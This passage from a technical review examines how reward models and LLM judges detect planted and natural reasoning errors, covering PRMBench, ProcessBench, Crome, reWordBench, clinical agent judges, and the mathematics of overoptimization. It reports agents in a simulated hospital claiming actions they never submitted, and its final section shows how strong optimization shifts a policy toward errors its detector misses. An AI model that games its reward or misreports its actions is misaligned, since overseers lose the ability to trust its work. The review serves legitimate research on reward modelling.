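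The mix of error types cannot explain Qwen's result on Sudoku. The program planted two types in equal numbers, and Qwen recognized 94% of them overall, so it recognized at least 88% of each type. The natural errors belonged to the same two types, so Qwen must have recognized natural errors less often than planted errors of the same type. For Gemma's multiplication errors, the mix could be the whole explanation. Three of the seven lines in a solution are additions, and half of the errors planted in those lines were carry errors, so carry errors were at most about 21% of all planted errors. A model that recognized only 20% of carry errors but all other errors would score 0.21 × 0.20 + 0.79 = 0.83 on planted errors, which is Gemma's score. If all its natural errors were carry errors, it would recognize 20% of them.

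A direct test would have each model redo the failed steps without seeing the wrong version, then compare how well it recognizes the errors it repeats with how well it recognizes the others. Giving each model the natural errors of the other two would also help. Wu and colleagues did neither. They did try having a language model write more realistic errors, but it often wrote in the text that it was making a mistake, or made errors that looked implausible.

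### When a reward model shares the policy's blind spots

The experiment measures self-correction, which is harder than what a reward model has to do. The model had to interrupt its own solution, so an admission of error had to be the most likely continuation. In the multiplication data, only about one line in 14 was wrong, which teaches a model to interrupt rarely. A reward model produces a score without needing to know the correct line, and a developer can choose a lower threshold for rejecting a step. But Wu and colleagues did not count false alarms, so the harm from extra false alarms at a lower threshold might have outweighed the benefit of catching more errors.

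Still, developers often build a reward model from the same base model as the policy, and the two may then fail on the same steps. Suppose a policy gets 10% of steps wrong, and a detector that redoes every step also gets 10% wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the detector errs on only 10% of the policy's wrong steps and catches at least 90% of them. If it repeats the policy's mistake on 80% of those steps, it catches 20%. The detectors in these two cases are equally good at solving problems, and a test on planted errors would not distinguish them, because neither would often make the same mistake as the program that planted the errors.

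The overlap is likely to be large when an error comes from something both models learned in pretraining, such as a misremembered formula, and small when the error is a chance slip. It also depends on whether the detector has something the policy lacked, such as a reference answer, a calculator or more time to reason. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), in *EngTrace*, cite evidence that language models used as judges agree with experts mainly on questions the models can answer themselves, unless they are given a correct reference answer. Using a different base model should reduce the overlap, though models trained on much of the same text may still share misconceptions.

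A reward model can still be useful when it shares a base model with the policy. Chi and Wang trained reward models on planted logical errors, and these were better than the base model at choosing among solutions the base model had written.

### Errors planted in formal logic

Chi and Wang's program starts from a correct chain of deductions and breaks one step in one of eleven ways. In one example, a rule requires exactly one of two statements to be true. Earlier steps have shown that the first is false, so the second must be true. In the damaged chain, the second is false as well, as if the rule were "both or neither". If other steps follow the broken one, a prover recomputes them from the altered facts, so they are consistent with the error, as later steps usually are after a natural mistake. The researchers then translate the correct and damaged chains into ordinary prose with the same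 names and background.

Some of the planted errors leave every statement true. In a chain about a baker, the damaged version skips a step and concludes that baking brings him joy before establishing a fact the conclusion depends on. The final answer is still right, so a detector has to detect the missing step. But the mix of errors is narrow, since three confusions between "and", "or" and "exactly one" make up 54% of the 20,000 training examples.

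The reward model scores each step and ranks each solution by its lowest-scoring step. For Qwen, choosing among eight solutions this way gave an average result of 0.615 on seven logic benchmarks, compared with 0.610 for a selector adapted to mathematics, 0.567 when the base model chose, and 0.540 for taking the most common answer. A perfect selector would have reached 0.800, so the reward model closed about a fifth of the gap between the base model and perfect selection.

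The comparison with voting is less clear for Llama, whose reward model scored 0.591. The paper reports an average of 0.574 for choosing the most common answer, but the seven results it lists average 0.609. One of those results is also higher than the one listed for a perfect selector, which is impossible, so at least one of the Llama figures must be wrong. These figures don't establish that the reward model beat voting.

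Chi and Wang also tested detection on ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues' collection of natural mathematical errors. Llama-3.1-8B had an average F1 of 4.1 before training, 10.0 after training on 5,000 planted examples and 19.2 after 20,000. With ProcessBench's version of F1, the lower of a model's accuracies on wrong and correct solutions is never higher than its score. On one set of olympiad problems, the score fell from 5.3 to 4.1 with 5,000 examples and rose to 18.6 with 20,000.

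Zheng and colleagues' own reward model, trained on human labels for mathematical steps, reached 56.5. Planted errors are only one possible reason for the gap. Chi and Wang's model was also trained on logic rather than mathematics, and it started from a general model, while Zheng and colleagues started from one specialized in mathematics. Separating these effects would require training the same base model on planted and natural errors from the same subject. Still, Chi and Wang's model improved from 4.1 to 19.2, so some of what it learned from planted errors in logic carried over to natural errors in mathematics.

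Even strong general models had trouble locating the planted errors. On 100 damaged chains, Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of steps correctly but found the first wrong step in only 82.5% of chains. The figures for GPT-5 were 86.6% and 57.5%.

### Whether planted and natural tests rank reward models alike

Planted errors may also be useful for testing. A developer choosing between several process reward models would prefer a test that takes little work to build, as long as the same model scored highest on it as on a test with natural errors.

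Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built such a test, *PRMBench*, from PRM800K, a dataset of mathematical solutions with human labels for each step. They had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions to contain a particular kind of fault, such as a contradiction between two steps, a missing condition or a theorem that does not apply. Some categories cover redundant steps and circular reasoning, which need not make a solution wrong. Volunteers checked 10% of the 6,216 examples and judged more than 92% of the changes correct. The benchmark's score combines F1 on correct steps with F1 on wrong ones. Random guessing gives 50, people scored 83.8, and the best models scored 68.8.

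*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) lists results on both benchmarks for eleven process reward models, including two PathFinder models by the same authors. The table uses the original papers' figures where they differ from those in this list.

| Process reward model | PRMBench (planted) | ProcessBench (natural) |
|---|---|---|
| PathFinder-7B | 67.7 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 73.5 |
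| Skywork-7B | 65.1 | 42.1 |
| PathFinder-7B, PRM800K only | 65.0 | 65.2 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 60.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 58.3 | 56.5 |
| RLHFlow-Mistral-8B | 54.4 | 28.4 |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 54.2 | 26.6 |
| Math-PSA-7B | 52.3 | 40.3 |
| Llemma-PRM800K-7B | 52.0 | 38.4 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.0 | 31.5 |

The two rankings mostly agree, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). The correlation rises to 0.85 if ProcessBench is limited to problems from MATH, the competition dataset that PRM800K also draws on, so part of the disagreement comes from ProcessBench's harder problems. Skywork-7B, for example, scored 70.8 on grade-school problems and 21.0 on the hardest set.

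Skywork's score on planted errors is uncertain because Song and colleagues report 65.1 in their main results but 36.2 in a later analysis. Pala and colleagues use the lower figure. In the later analysis by Song and colleagues, Skywork accepted only 30.1% of correct steps, which suggests a badly chosen threshold. With the lower score, the correlation between the full rankings falls to 0.65.

Most of the agreement comes from four models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which have the four highest scores on natural errors and also do well on planted ones. Among the other seven, the correlation is 0.46 using Skywork's higher score and −0.29 using its lower one. Five of those seven score within 5 points of random guessing on planted errors, so their ranking on those errors means little. A test with planted errors could therefore separate the strong models in this group from the weak ones, but it was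 a poor guide to how the weak ones ranked on natural errors.

Testing on planted errors also led to the same choices about training data as testing on natural ones. PathFinder first predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error or an inconsistency, then uses those predictions to score the step. Adding 50,000 solutions by a weaker model, Mistral-7B, to the training data raised its score from 65.0 to 67.7 on planted errors and from 65.2 to 69.5 on natural ones. Adding another 150,000 lowered both scores slightly.

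This comparison has two limitations. First, Song and colleagues planted errors in solutions from both the training and test parts of PRM800K, so models trained on that dataset may have seen the original versions. Second, most of these reward models were trained on solutions that models wrote normally, labeled by people or by how often further attempts reached the right answer, so the comparison doesn't show how training on planted errors affects a reward model.

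Neither benchmark is a good guide to how well a reward model selects solutions. Song and colleagues used seven reward models to choose the best of eight solutions by QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The results had almost no correlation with scores on planted errors (−0.05), but they ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1%, so there was little variation to predict. Math-Shepherd, the worst of the seven at detecting planted errors, was the second best selector.

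Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, found a larger split between detecting natural errors and guiding a policy. They trained one version of a reward model on labels for individual steps and another on labels for final answers. The step-label version did slightly better on ProcessBench, at 58.3 against 56.2. But when they used the scores to choose which partial solutions to continue, the policy solved 59.7% of problems with the step-label version and 69.5% with the final-answer version. The final-answer version also worked better as a reward in reinforcement learning.

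### Flawed steps behind correct answers

Few researchers have tested the same detector on both planted and natural errors in the same kind of reasoning. Gull and colleagues nearly do so, using engineering problems generated by 150 Python templates. Each template computes every intermediate quantity, which gives the detector a reference solution. One check recomputes the arithmetic shown in a response. A language model that is given the reference steps then judges the remaining steps.

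The test for planted errors used 60 solutions that misstated a rule but still had the right answer. The checks that did not use a language model caught none of them, and each of four language models labeled at most about a third as errors. For natural errors, experts marked the flawed steps in 300 responses by five models. The arithmetic check and the language model together found 36% of the flawed steps in responses with correct answers.

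In this study, the planted errors were about as hard to detect as the natural ones. The two results are only roughly comparable, because Gull and colleagues did not design the study as a comparison. The planted errors were all of one type, while the natural ones included arithmetic slips that a program can find. A person who plants a wrong rule but keeps the right answer removes the easiest clue, which is a wrong answer. Contractors similarly made errors harder to detect when they looked for bugs that an existing critic would miss. The flags were fairly reliable. An expert reached a decision on 189 of the arithmetic flags, and 171 of those pointed to real slips.

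### Faults in the runs of clinical agents

An AI agent takes actions as well as writing text, so it can reach the right answer through the wrong actions. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, studied agents that look up patients' records and place medical orders in a simulated hospital system. The study made 416 faulty copies of 193 correct runs, each with one planted fault. There were eight types of fault, such as a wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. When a fault changed a value mentioned in the final answer, the study changed the answer to match. It also reran altered lookups to get real responses from the system.

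Six language models judged the damaged and intact runs separately. The main measure is

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n,

where n is the number of pairs, b₁₀ counts pairs in which the judge flags only the damaged run, and b₀₁ counts pairs in which it flags only the intact one. A judge that flags everything has perfect recall but a Δ of 0. The table shows the average for the six judges when they had instructions to check each step.

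| What the judge sees | Δ, final answer unchanged | Δ, final answer changed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Answer and actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Answer, actions and system responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| All of these and the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

If a fault changes nothing that the judge can see, the two inputs are identical and the expected Δ is 0, however good the judge is. Showing the system's responses helped most with misreported values, because the judge could then check the values against the responses. The agent's reasoning made those faults harder to detect, lowering Δ by 0.18. Harmless edits, such as rearranging the fields of an order, had little effect, so the judges weren't just reacting to signs of editing.

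The study provides less evidence about natural faults. Two agents, built on gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B, produced 1,260 unmodified runs. The benchmark's own grader accepted 587 of them, and a stricter program that checks each step flagged nine of those. In all nine, the agent correctly placed no order but never looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision. The grader also accepted all 38 runs with the planted version of this fault, which deletes the lookup but keeps an order that depends on it. The planted faults therefore exposed a weakness in the grader that also affected natural runs, though rarely.

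Of all 1,260 runs, including those the grader rejected, 25% broke at least one of the program's rules. The most common problems were missing laboratory checks, incorrect orders and actions that the agent reported but never submitted. The closest planted types are skipped checks, orders that ignore a laboratory result and false reports of completion. Judges who saw the whole run flagged 95% of the skipped checks, 78% of the orders and 80% of the false reports, compared with 84% of all planted faults. If the judges caught natural faults of each type as often as planted ones, a shift toward these three types would barely change recall.

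Nobody has checked that last condition, because Ghafouri did not run the judges on the faulty natural runs. It may not hold, because a natural run can contain several faults, and the agent's later actions may depend on the first one. In addition, 32 of the 34 intact runs with medication orders came from a script, so the wrong doses were mostly in runs that no agent had written. Running the six judges on the runs that broke a rule, together with human review, would give a direct comparison.

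In deployment, the best judge's precision would be only 25% if 1% of runs contained a fault, and 63% if 5% did.

The study also tested whether judges favor agents from their own model family. An apparent difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for the type of fault. This does not rule out shared blind spots, because a program, not the agents, introduced the faults.

Other results suggest that judges from different families can share blind spots. The six judges came from three families, but combining them raised Δ only from 0.81, for the best single judge, to about 0.85, because they tended to miss the same faults. Most of the judges missed 18 of the more dangerous faults, all of which were misreported values. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had accepted a run with this kind of fault. In nine of them, the judge noted that the reported value contradicted the patient's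 record but still called the run safe.

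## Preference reward models trained on edited responses

A judge in the simulated hospital could check a dose against the patient's record, but most requests to a chatbot have no such standard. An explanation of global warming can be accurate but hard to follow, or pleasant to read without answering the question. Reward models for open-ended responses therefore usually learn from comparisons between two responses that models wrote normally, and they also learn any bias toward length or formatting in those comparisons.

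A harmful edit to such a response worsens a quality like accuracy or relevance, while a harmless one changes only a surface trait like wording or layout. A reward model is sensitive if its scores fall after harmful edits, and invariant if they hold steady after harmless ones. Neither property implies the other. A model that gives every response a 5 is invariant but catches no errors. The fine-tuned versions of CLIP had the opposite problem, giving low scores to reworded captions that were still correct.

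### Harmless edits that change the ranking

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested invariance using RewardBench, a standard collection of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Many of the worse responses are ordinary model outputs, but in the code examples people inserted a bug into a correct function.

The team applied 28 transformations that should leave the ranking unchanged. Some follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases, or translation into Spanish and back. The rest each target one subject, such as Python code, where a program renames the variables and removes unneeded spaces. Most transformations change both responses in the same way, so the better response should still rank higher even if an edit makes the text uglier.

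All ten of the leading reward models they tested lost accuracy, in many cases falling below the 50% expected from guessing. One reason is that some of the original accuracy on the math examples came from formatting. In RewardBench, every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one puts it under the heading "# Answer". When the team swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. Among the seven models that score responses directly, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 transformations.

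### Training on paraphrases

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues then trained a reward model to ignore wording. They had Llama-3-70B paraphrase every response in HelpSteer2, a dataset of scored conversations, and minimized

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

where s is the human score, ỹ is the paraphrase and α is 10. The first term fits the score, and the second penalizes any difference between the scores of the response and its paraphrase. The table gives ranking accuracy in percent, before and after the transformations.

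| Part of RewardBench | Standard, original | Standard, transformed | Paraphrase-trained, original | Paraphrase-trained, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The benefit extended to edits the model had never trained on. Even with paraphrases left out of the test, the loss of accuracy shrank from 15.9 to 8.3 points on Chat and from 21.9 to 16.6 on Reasoning. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples, without the second term, helped less.

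However, accuracy on the original responses fell in all four parts, by 1.7 to 5.7 points, which accounts for some of the narrowing in the gap between original and transformed accuracy. On Chat, the gap narrowed by 7.4 points, of which 3.1 came from doing worse on the originals. On Safety, the new model did worse both before and after the transformations, and the gap narrowed only because accuracy on the originals fell further. The team argues that overfitting to the benchmark inflates the original figures. The results on the math formats support this, but overfitting doesn't explain the lower accuracy on transformed safety prompts. A plausible reason is that the HelpSteer2 data contain no explicit safety examples, so the model learned to ignore wording without learning which safety differences matter.

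The paraphrase-trained reward model also selected better responses. Each reward model picked one of 64 responses that a policy wrote to each prompt, and Llama-3-70B, acting as judge, preferred the paraphrase-trained model's choice in up to 59% of comparisons. The responses were natural, and the policy had not been trained against either reward model. In a second test, the team fine-tuned the policy once on the selected responses, and the paraphrase-trained model again led to better outputs. The judge measured overall preference, so neither result shows that the reward model caught more errors.

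### How Crome edits responses

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, train reward models for sensitivity and invariance together. Their method, Crome, starts from about 60,000 response pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset. In an example from the paper's 2025 preprint, a user asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming.

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the question and both responses, and names five qualities that matter for this question, with weights. For the table it chose accuracy (0.30), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.20), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.10).
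2. For each quality, it lists five things that would raise or lower it. An explanation of how greenhouse gases trap heat, for instance, raises accuracy.
3. It rewrites the better response five times, each time making one quality worse, and the worse response five times, each time improving one quality. Each rewrite forms a pair with the response it came from.
4. A language model checks that each rewrite clearly changed the intended quality and nothing else. In the example nine of the ten rewrites passed, and the attempt to make the worse response more concise failed.
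5. The program places pairs of responses under an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie. In one case, two answers about the themes of a seventeenth-century comedy appear under a question about the data cable standards RS232 and RS485.
6. A reward model trained only on the original data judges every new pair. The researchers keep a pair if the model's probability differs from the correct one by more than 0.2, and discard the rest as too easy. The correct probability is 1 or 0 for a preference and 0.5 for a tie.

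The new pairs initially make the dataset about 21 times as large as the original, and filtering brings this down to 3.5 times.

Before filtering, half of the rewrites are improvements, so a reward model can't do well by penalizing anything that looks edited. The movie reviews that workers edited in both directions had the same safeguard.

The rewrites still change more than the intended quality. In the example, the rewrite that made the worse response more accurate also made it longer, by adding explanations of heat trapping and dark surfaces. A model trained on such pairs could learn to reward length. The tied pairs, which place the same two responses under a question that neither answers, are meant to prevent this.

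The preprint includes a proof that, in a simplified setting, adding surface traits barely increases the number of examples needed to learn the true reward. The proof assumes that edits are perfect and that changing a quality never changes a surface trait. The accuracy rewrite doesn't meet the second assumption, and the preprint lists imperfect edits among the method's limitations.

### The loss for ties

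For pairs with a preference, Crome uses the ordinary pairwise loss. For ties it adds

−½[log σ(δ) + log σ(−δ)],

where δ is the difference between the two scores. This term is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. A gap of 2 in either direction raises it to 1.13. (The paper's formula subtracts the tie term, which would reward large gaps, but its description makes clear that the term should be added.)

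The combination pushes the reward model to read the question. Suppose that a pair appears once under its own question with a preference and once under an unrelated question as a tie. A model that ignores the question has to give the same score gap Δ both times. The total loss is then

−1.5 log σ(Δ) − 0.5 log(1 − σ(Δ)),

which is lowest when σ(Δ) = 0.75. However much it trains, such a model does best by giving the better response only a 75% chance of being preferred. A model that uses the question can approach 100% under the right question and 50% under the wrong one.

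### Results on fixed test sets

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with a standard reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that adds responses from other questions. They built two versions of each from Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model: one that compares two responses and picks the better one, and one that scores each response separately, as most reinforcement learning requires. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

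| Design | Method | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads both together | Standard | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| Reads both together | RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Reads both together | Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |
| Scores separately | Standard | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Scores separately | RRM | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
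| Scores separately | Crome | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

These are averages over three training runs, and Crome's overall figures varied by less than 0.3 points between runs. Crome also had the highest average with two other base models. Its rewrites did not target RewardBench's errors, so these results are good evidence that training on edits can improve the ranking of responses from other sources, including natural ones.

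Extra data and a strong teacher don't fully explain the gains. Giving RRM 50% more ordinary data left its score at 82.6. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote the edits, scored 85.0 as a judge on RewardBench, about 3 points below the reward model trained with its edits. A reward model trained with edits from a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, scored 85.2. Crome's lead over RRM also depends on the quality of the original data. It shrank from 5.3 points to 1.8 with 20,000 pairs from Skywork, a stronger dataset.

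To test harmless edits, the researchers rebuilt 23 of the reWordBench transformations. When the models read both responses together, accuracy averaged 60.0% for the standard model, 64.7% for RRM and 72.7% for Crome. Crome beat RRM on 21 of the 23. The gains reached about 50 points on two prompts that try to make a model abandon its safety rules, and 24.5 points on swapped math formats.

Crome did 31 points worse than RRM on one transformation, which adds the wrong program after the correct one and the correct program after the wrong one. The added code comes after a return statement, so it never runs. To rank these programs correctly, a reward model has to work out which part runs, so learning to ignore surface traits may not help.

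On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, which contain natural responses like those in the original training data, the standard model scored 74.6%, RRM 75.2% and Crome 74.0%, so the edits did not help there. An AI model produced UltraFeedback's labels, and those labels may favor some of the traits that Crome learns to ignore. A reward model that agreed with them slightly less often could therefore still judge responses better.

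RewardBench 2, a newer and harder test, gives a mixed picture as well.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Standard (%) | RRM (%) | Crome (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 58.7 | 55.8 | 65.3 |
| Safety | 54.9 | 57.3 | 66.7 |
| Staying on topic | 58.6 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Math | 63.9 | 66.1 | 61.8 |
| Precise instructions | 33.8 | 37.5 | 31.9 |

Crome did best on factuality and safety and worst on math and precise instructions, such as a limit on the number of words. The wrong responses in the math and precise-instruction parts are ordinary model outputs, while the factuality and safety parts also include responses that models were prompted to get wrong. This would fit a reward model that catches deliberate errors better than natural ones. But Crome and the standard model differ by only four of 183 problems in math and three of 160 in precise instructions. The subjects also differ, and an instruction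 to worsen "accuracy" may rarely produce the kind of slip that a model makes in a long calculation.

### What the tied pairs add

Srivastava and colleagues also trained versions of Crome with other kinds of ties. One kind pairs a response with its paraphrase. For another, they rewrote the worse response to match the better one's content while keeping its original style. The table shows how many points each version gained over RRM.

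| New training pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rewrites only | +3.5 | +9.2 |
| With ties under unrelated questions | +5.4 | +8.1 |
| With paraphrase ties | +3.3 | +9.9 |
| With matched-content ties | +3.4 | +12.5 |
| With unrelated questions and matched content | +4.6 | +11.3 |

The rewrites that changed quality produced most of the improvement on both tests, although the paper credits the ties with making the reward model robust. Even without ties, these rewrites made the model much less responsive to harmless edits, possibly because a model that has learned to recognize accuracy and relevance relies less on surface clues.

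Ties under unrelated questions helped mainly on Chat Hard, where they raised accuracy by almost 8 points over rewrites alone. They made almost no difference on Safety and Reasoning. They also slightly lowered accuracy on reWordBench, which tests whether a model ignores harmless edits, while matched-content ties raised it by 3.3 points. The version that did best on RewardBench's errors was the worst of the five on reWordBench.

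### Selecting from and training a policy

The best-of-n tests used natural responses from Gemma-2-9B. With four responses to each RewardBench prompt, GPT-4 judged Crome's choice better than RRM's 28% of the time and RRM's better 14% of the time; the rest were ties. With 32 responses, the figures were 45% and 22%. Crome won about two thirds of the decided comparisons in both cases, so its advantage held when there were more responses to choose from. It also chose correct solutions to grade-school math problems somewhat more often than the other two reward models.

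Results on WildGuardTest, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, show what stricter selection can reveal. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts for which the selected response was harmful.

| Responses per prompt | Standard | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8 | 32.5 | 32.2 |
| 8 | 38.5 | 38.2 | 36.4 |
| 32 | 42.1 | 41.7 | 39.4 |

Crome was the safest selector, and its lead grew with the number of responses. But with all three reward models, choosing from more responses made the outputs more harmful. The policy was the same throughout, so the increase came from selection alone. The reward models often scored a harmful response above a refusal, and a larger pool more often contained such a response. Going from 2 to 32 responses raised harmfulness by 9.4 points with the standard model and 7.2 with Crome, so Crome's edits reduced the increase by about a quarter.

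Only one Crome experiment trained a policy. In each of three rounds, the policy, Gemma-2-9B, wrote four responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. The policy then trained on those pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that compares a policy's responses with those of a reference model, the Crome-trained policy won 59.9% of comparisons after adjusting for length. The RRM-trained policy won 56.2%, and the one trained with the standard reward model won 52.4%. Without the adjustment, the RRM-trained policy won slightly more than the Crome-trained one, 79.6% against 78.5%.

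These responses come from an optimized policy, but the experiment measured only their overall quality. It shows that Crome was a better training signal than the alternatives. Nobody labeled the errors that remained in the responses, so the experiment doesn't measure Crome's recall on the trained policy's errors.

### Length, format and flattery

Crome was much less biased toward long responses than the other models. In 761 RewardBench pairs, the correct response is at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one. Crome chose correctly in 83.2% of them, compared with 67.7% for RRM and 63.5% for the standard model. Some of this gain may reflect better judgment about safety, since the correct response to a harmful request is often a short refusal.

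The policy trained with Crome still wrote long responses, with an average length of 3,445 on AlpacaEval, compared with 3,572 for the policy trained with the standard model. ODIN, an earlier method that learns separate rewards for quality and length, reduced the average to 1,866, but its policy won only 41.5% of comparisons after the length adjustment. A reward model can thus prefer the shorter response in most pairs where that response is clearly better and still encourage long responses. When a policy's candidates are all acceptable, small differences may determine which one the reward model scores highest, and those differences can still favor length.

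Editing surface traits directly worked less well. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced the qualities Gemini had chosen with five fixed traits (emoji, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice), accuracy on RewardBench fell well below that of normal Crome. A trait that is irrelevant to one question can be important for another. In the global warming example, format counts as a quality because the user asked for a table, so a method that always treated format as irrelevant would give the wrong label.

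Flattery raises the same difficulty. Adding "Great question!" to a response is harmless, so the two versions should tie, but agreeing with a user's mistaken belief is an error, and labeling that pair a tie would teach the reward model to accept it. None of the tests of Crome isolates flattery. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues address length and an overly agreeable tone without editing responses. They train a second model to reconstruct the prompt's intent from the response, and use the reconstruction error to guide the reward model's training. A response full of praise for the user would presumably reveal little about what the user asked.

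### Matching the response to the question

A response can be accurate and well written but answer a different question. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models detect this. It uses pairs of similar instructions, such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM. Each instruction has its own correct response, so swapping the responses makes both wrong while leaving their text natural and unedited.

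Reward models built from LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight model, chose the matching response 53.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, while people chose it 82.8% of the time. Training on responses with some words replaced by synonyms raised the models' accuracy only to 56.5%. Replacing words with synonyms is a harmless edit, so training the models to ignore such edits did little to help them notice meaningful differences. However, the small model may have limited what any method could achieve.

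Shen and colleagues then trained two policies on questions from the Stack Exchange websites, one with a standard reward model and the other with a reward model trained on contrasting instructions. In a comparison on 500 questions, people found the second policy's responses more useful. The second reward model had learned to tell which response fits which question, so the result supports training for sensitivity. Like the Crome study, this one measured the quality of an optimized policy's responses, not the reward model's recall on them.

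*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models for mathematics use the question at all. It leaves each policy's solutions unchanged and either deletes the question or replaces it with another. These reward models estimate whether a solution is correct and were not trained on preferences, but the test also applies to preference reward models. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on four math benchmarks.

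| Policy and reward model | No selection | Full input | Question deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Skywork-7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B with an 8B outcome reward model, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 |

Deleting the question barely changed the gain from selection with the Qwen policy, but it removed about 3 of the 10 points that selection had added with the weaker Llama policy. Replacing the question with a different one removed almost all of the gain for Qwen and left Llama scoring slightly lower than with no selection.

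Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is coherent but do not understand how it follows from the problem. The results partly support this, but deleting the question may remove little information, because a solution usually restates the numbers and the goal. The reward models' scores also changed strongly when the question and the solution disagreed, and changing the numbers in the question often altered the scores more than deleting the question did, so the models were evidently comparing the solution with the question.

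The finding is more troubling for natural errors that don't make the solution contradict itself, such as misreading the question. Unless the policy rarely makes these errors, a reward model that selects almost as well without the question probably catches few of them.

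## How optimization turns missed errors into reward hacking

In best-of-n selection, a missed error does limited harm because the policy doesn't change. Reinforcement learning can turn an occasional missed error into the policy's usual answer. How common the error becomes depends on how the detector scores missed errors relative to correct work and how easily the policy can produce them.

### The best policy for a flawed reward

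Developers often limit how far a policy may move in pursuit of reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective for training from human feedback. For a single prompt, the policy π maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the policy before training. The KL divergence, Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)), measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and β is the price of moving. A small β means strong optimization.

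Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the maximum lies where r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) has the same value for every response y. Solving for π gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

Suppose a policy answers a very hard problem correctly 1% of the time. Another 5% of its answers contain errors that the detector misses, and the other 94% contain errors that it catches, so the detector's recall is 94/99, or about 95%. Accepted answers earn 1 and rejected answers earn 0. With β = 0.05, optimization multiplies the odds of an accepted answer over a rejected one by exp(1/β), or about 485 million. Almost no caught errors remain, and the average reward is almost 1. But correct answers and missed errors have grown by the same factor, so there are still five missed errors for every correct answer. The policy's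 accuracy has risen from 1% to only 17%, and a smaller β cannot raise it further. The detector's recall on the new policy is close to zero, because almost all the remaining errors are ones it misses.

In a second invented example, the policy starts out much better, but the detector scores the errors it misses slightly higher than correct answers. Correct answers make up 60% of the policy's answers and get a reward of 1.0, missed errors make up 5% and get 1.2, and caught errors make up 35% and get 0.

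| β | Correct | Missed errors | Caught errors | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 5% | 35% | 0.66 |
| 1 | 76% | 8% | 16% | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 81% | 18% | 0.3% | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 62% | 38% | 0% | 1.08 |
| 0.05 | 18% | 82% | 0% | 1.16 |

Mild optimization helps because it mostly removes errors that the reward model catches. Stronger optimization then replaces correct answers with errors that the reward model misses, and accuracy falls to 18% while the reward keeps rising.

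The two examples differ in the gap, which is the reward for a missed error minus the reward for correct work. Training multiplies the odds of a missed error against a correct answer by exp(gap/β). With no gap, the odds stay the same, so missed errors limit how much accuracy can improve. With a gap of 0.2 and β = 0.05, the odds grow by a factor of 55 and accuracy falls. If the detector in the second example had scored its missed errors at 0.8 instead of 1.2, the same training would have produced 99.8% accuracy. Recall before training is 87.5% either way, so it does not capture this difference.

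Researchers call the rise and fall in the table overoptimization. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it for learned reward models in 2022 and found, according to *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), that larger reward models delay the decline but do not prevent it. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the detector's training data. Early on, high scores go with good work, but strong optimization moves the policy toward kinds of responses that were rare in those data, and the detector scores these less reliably.

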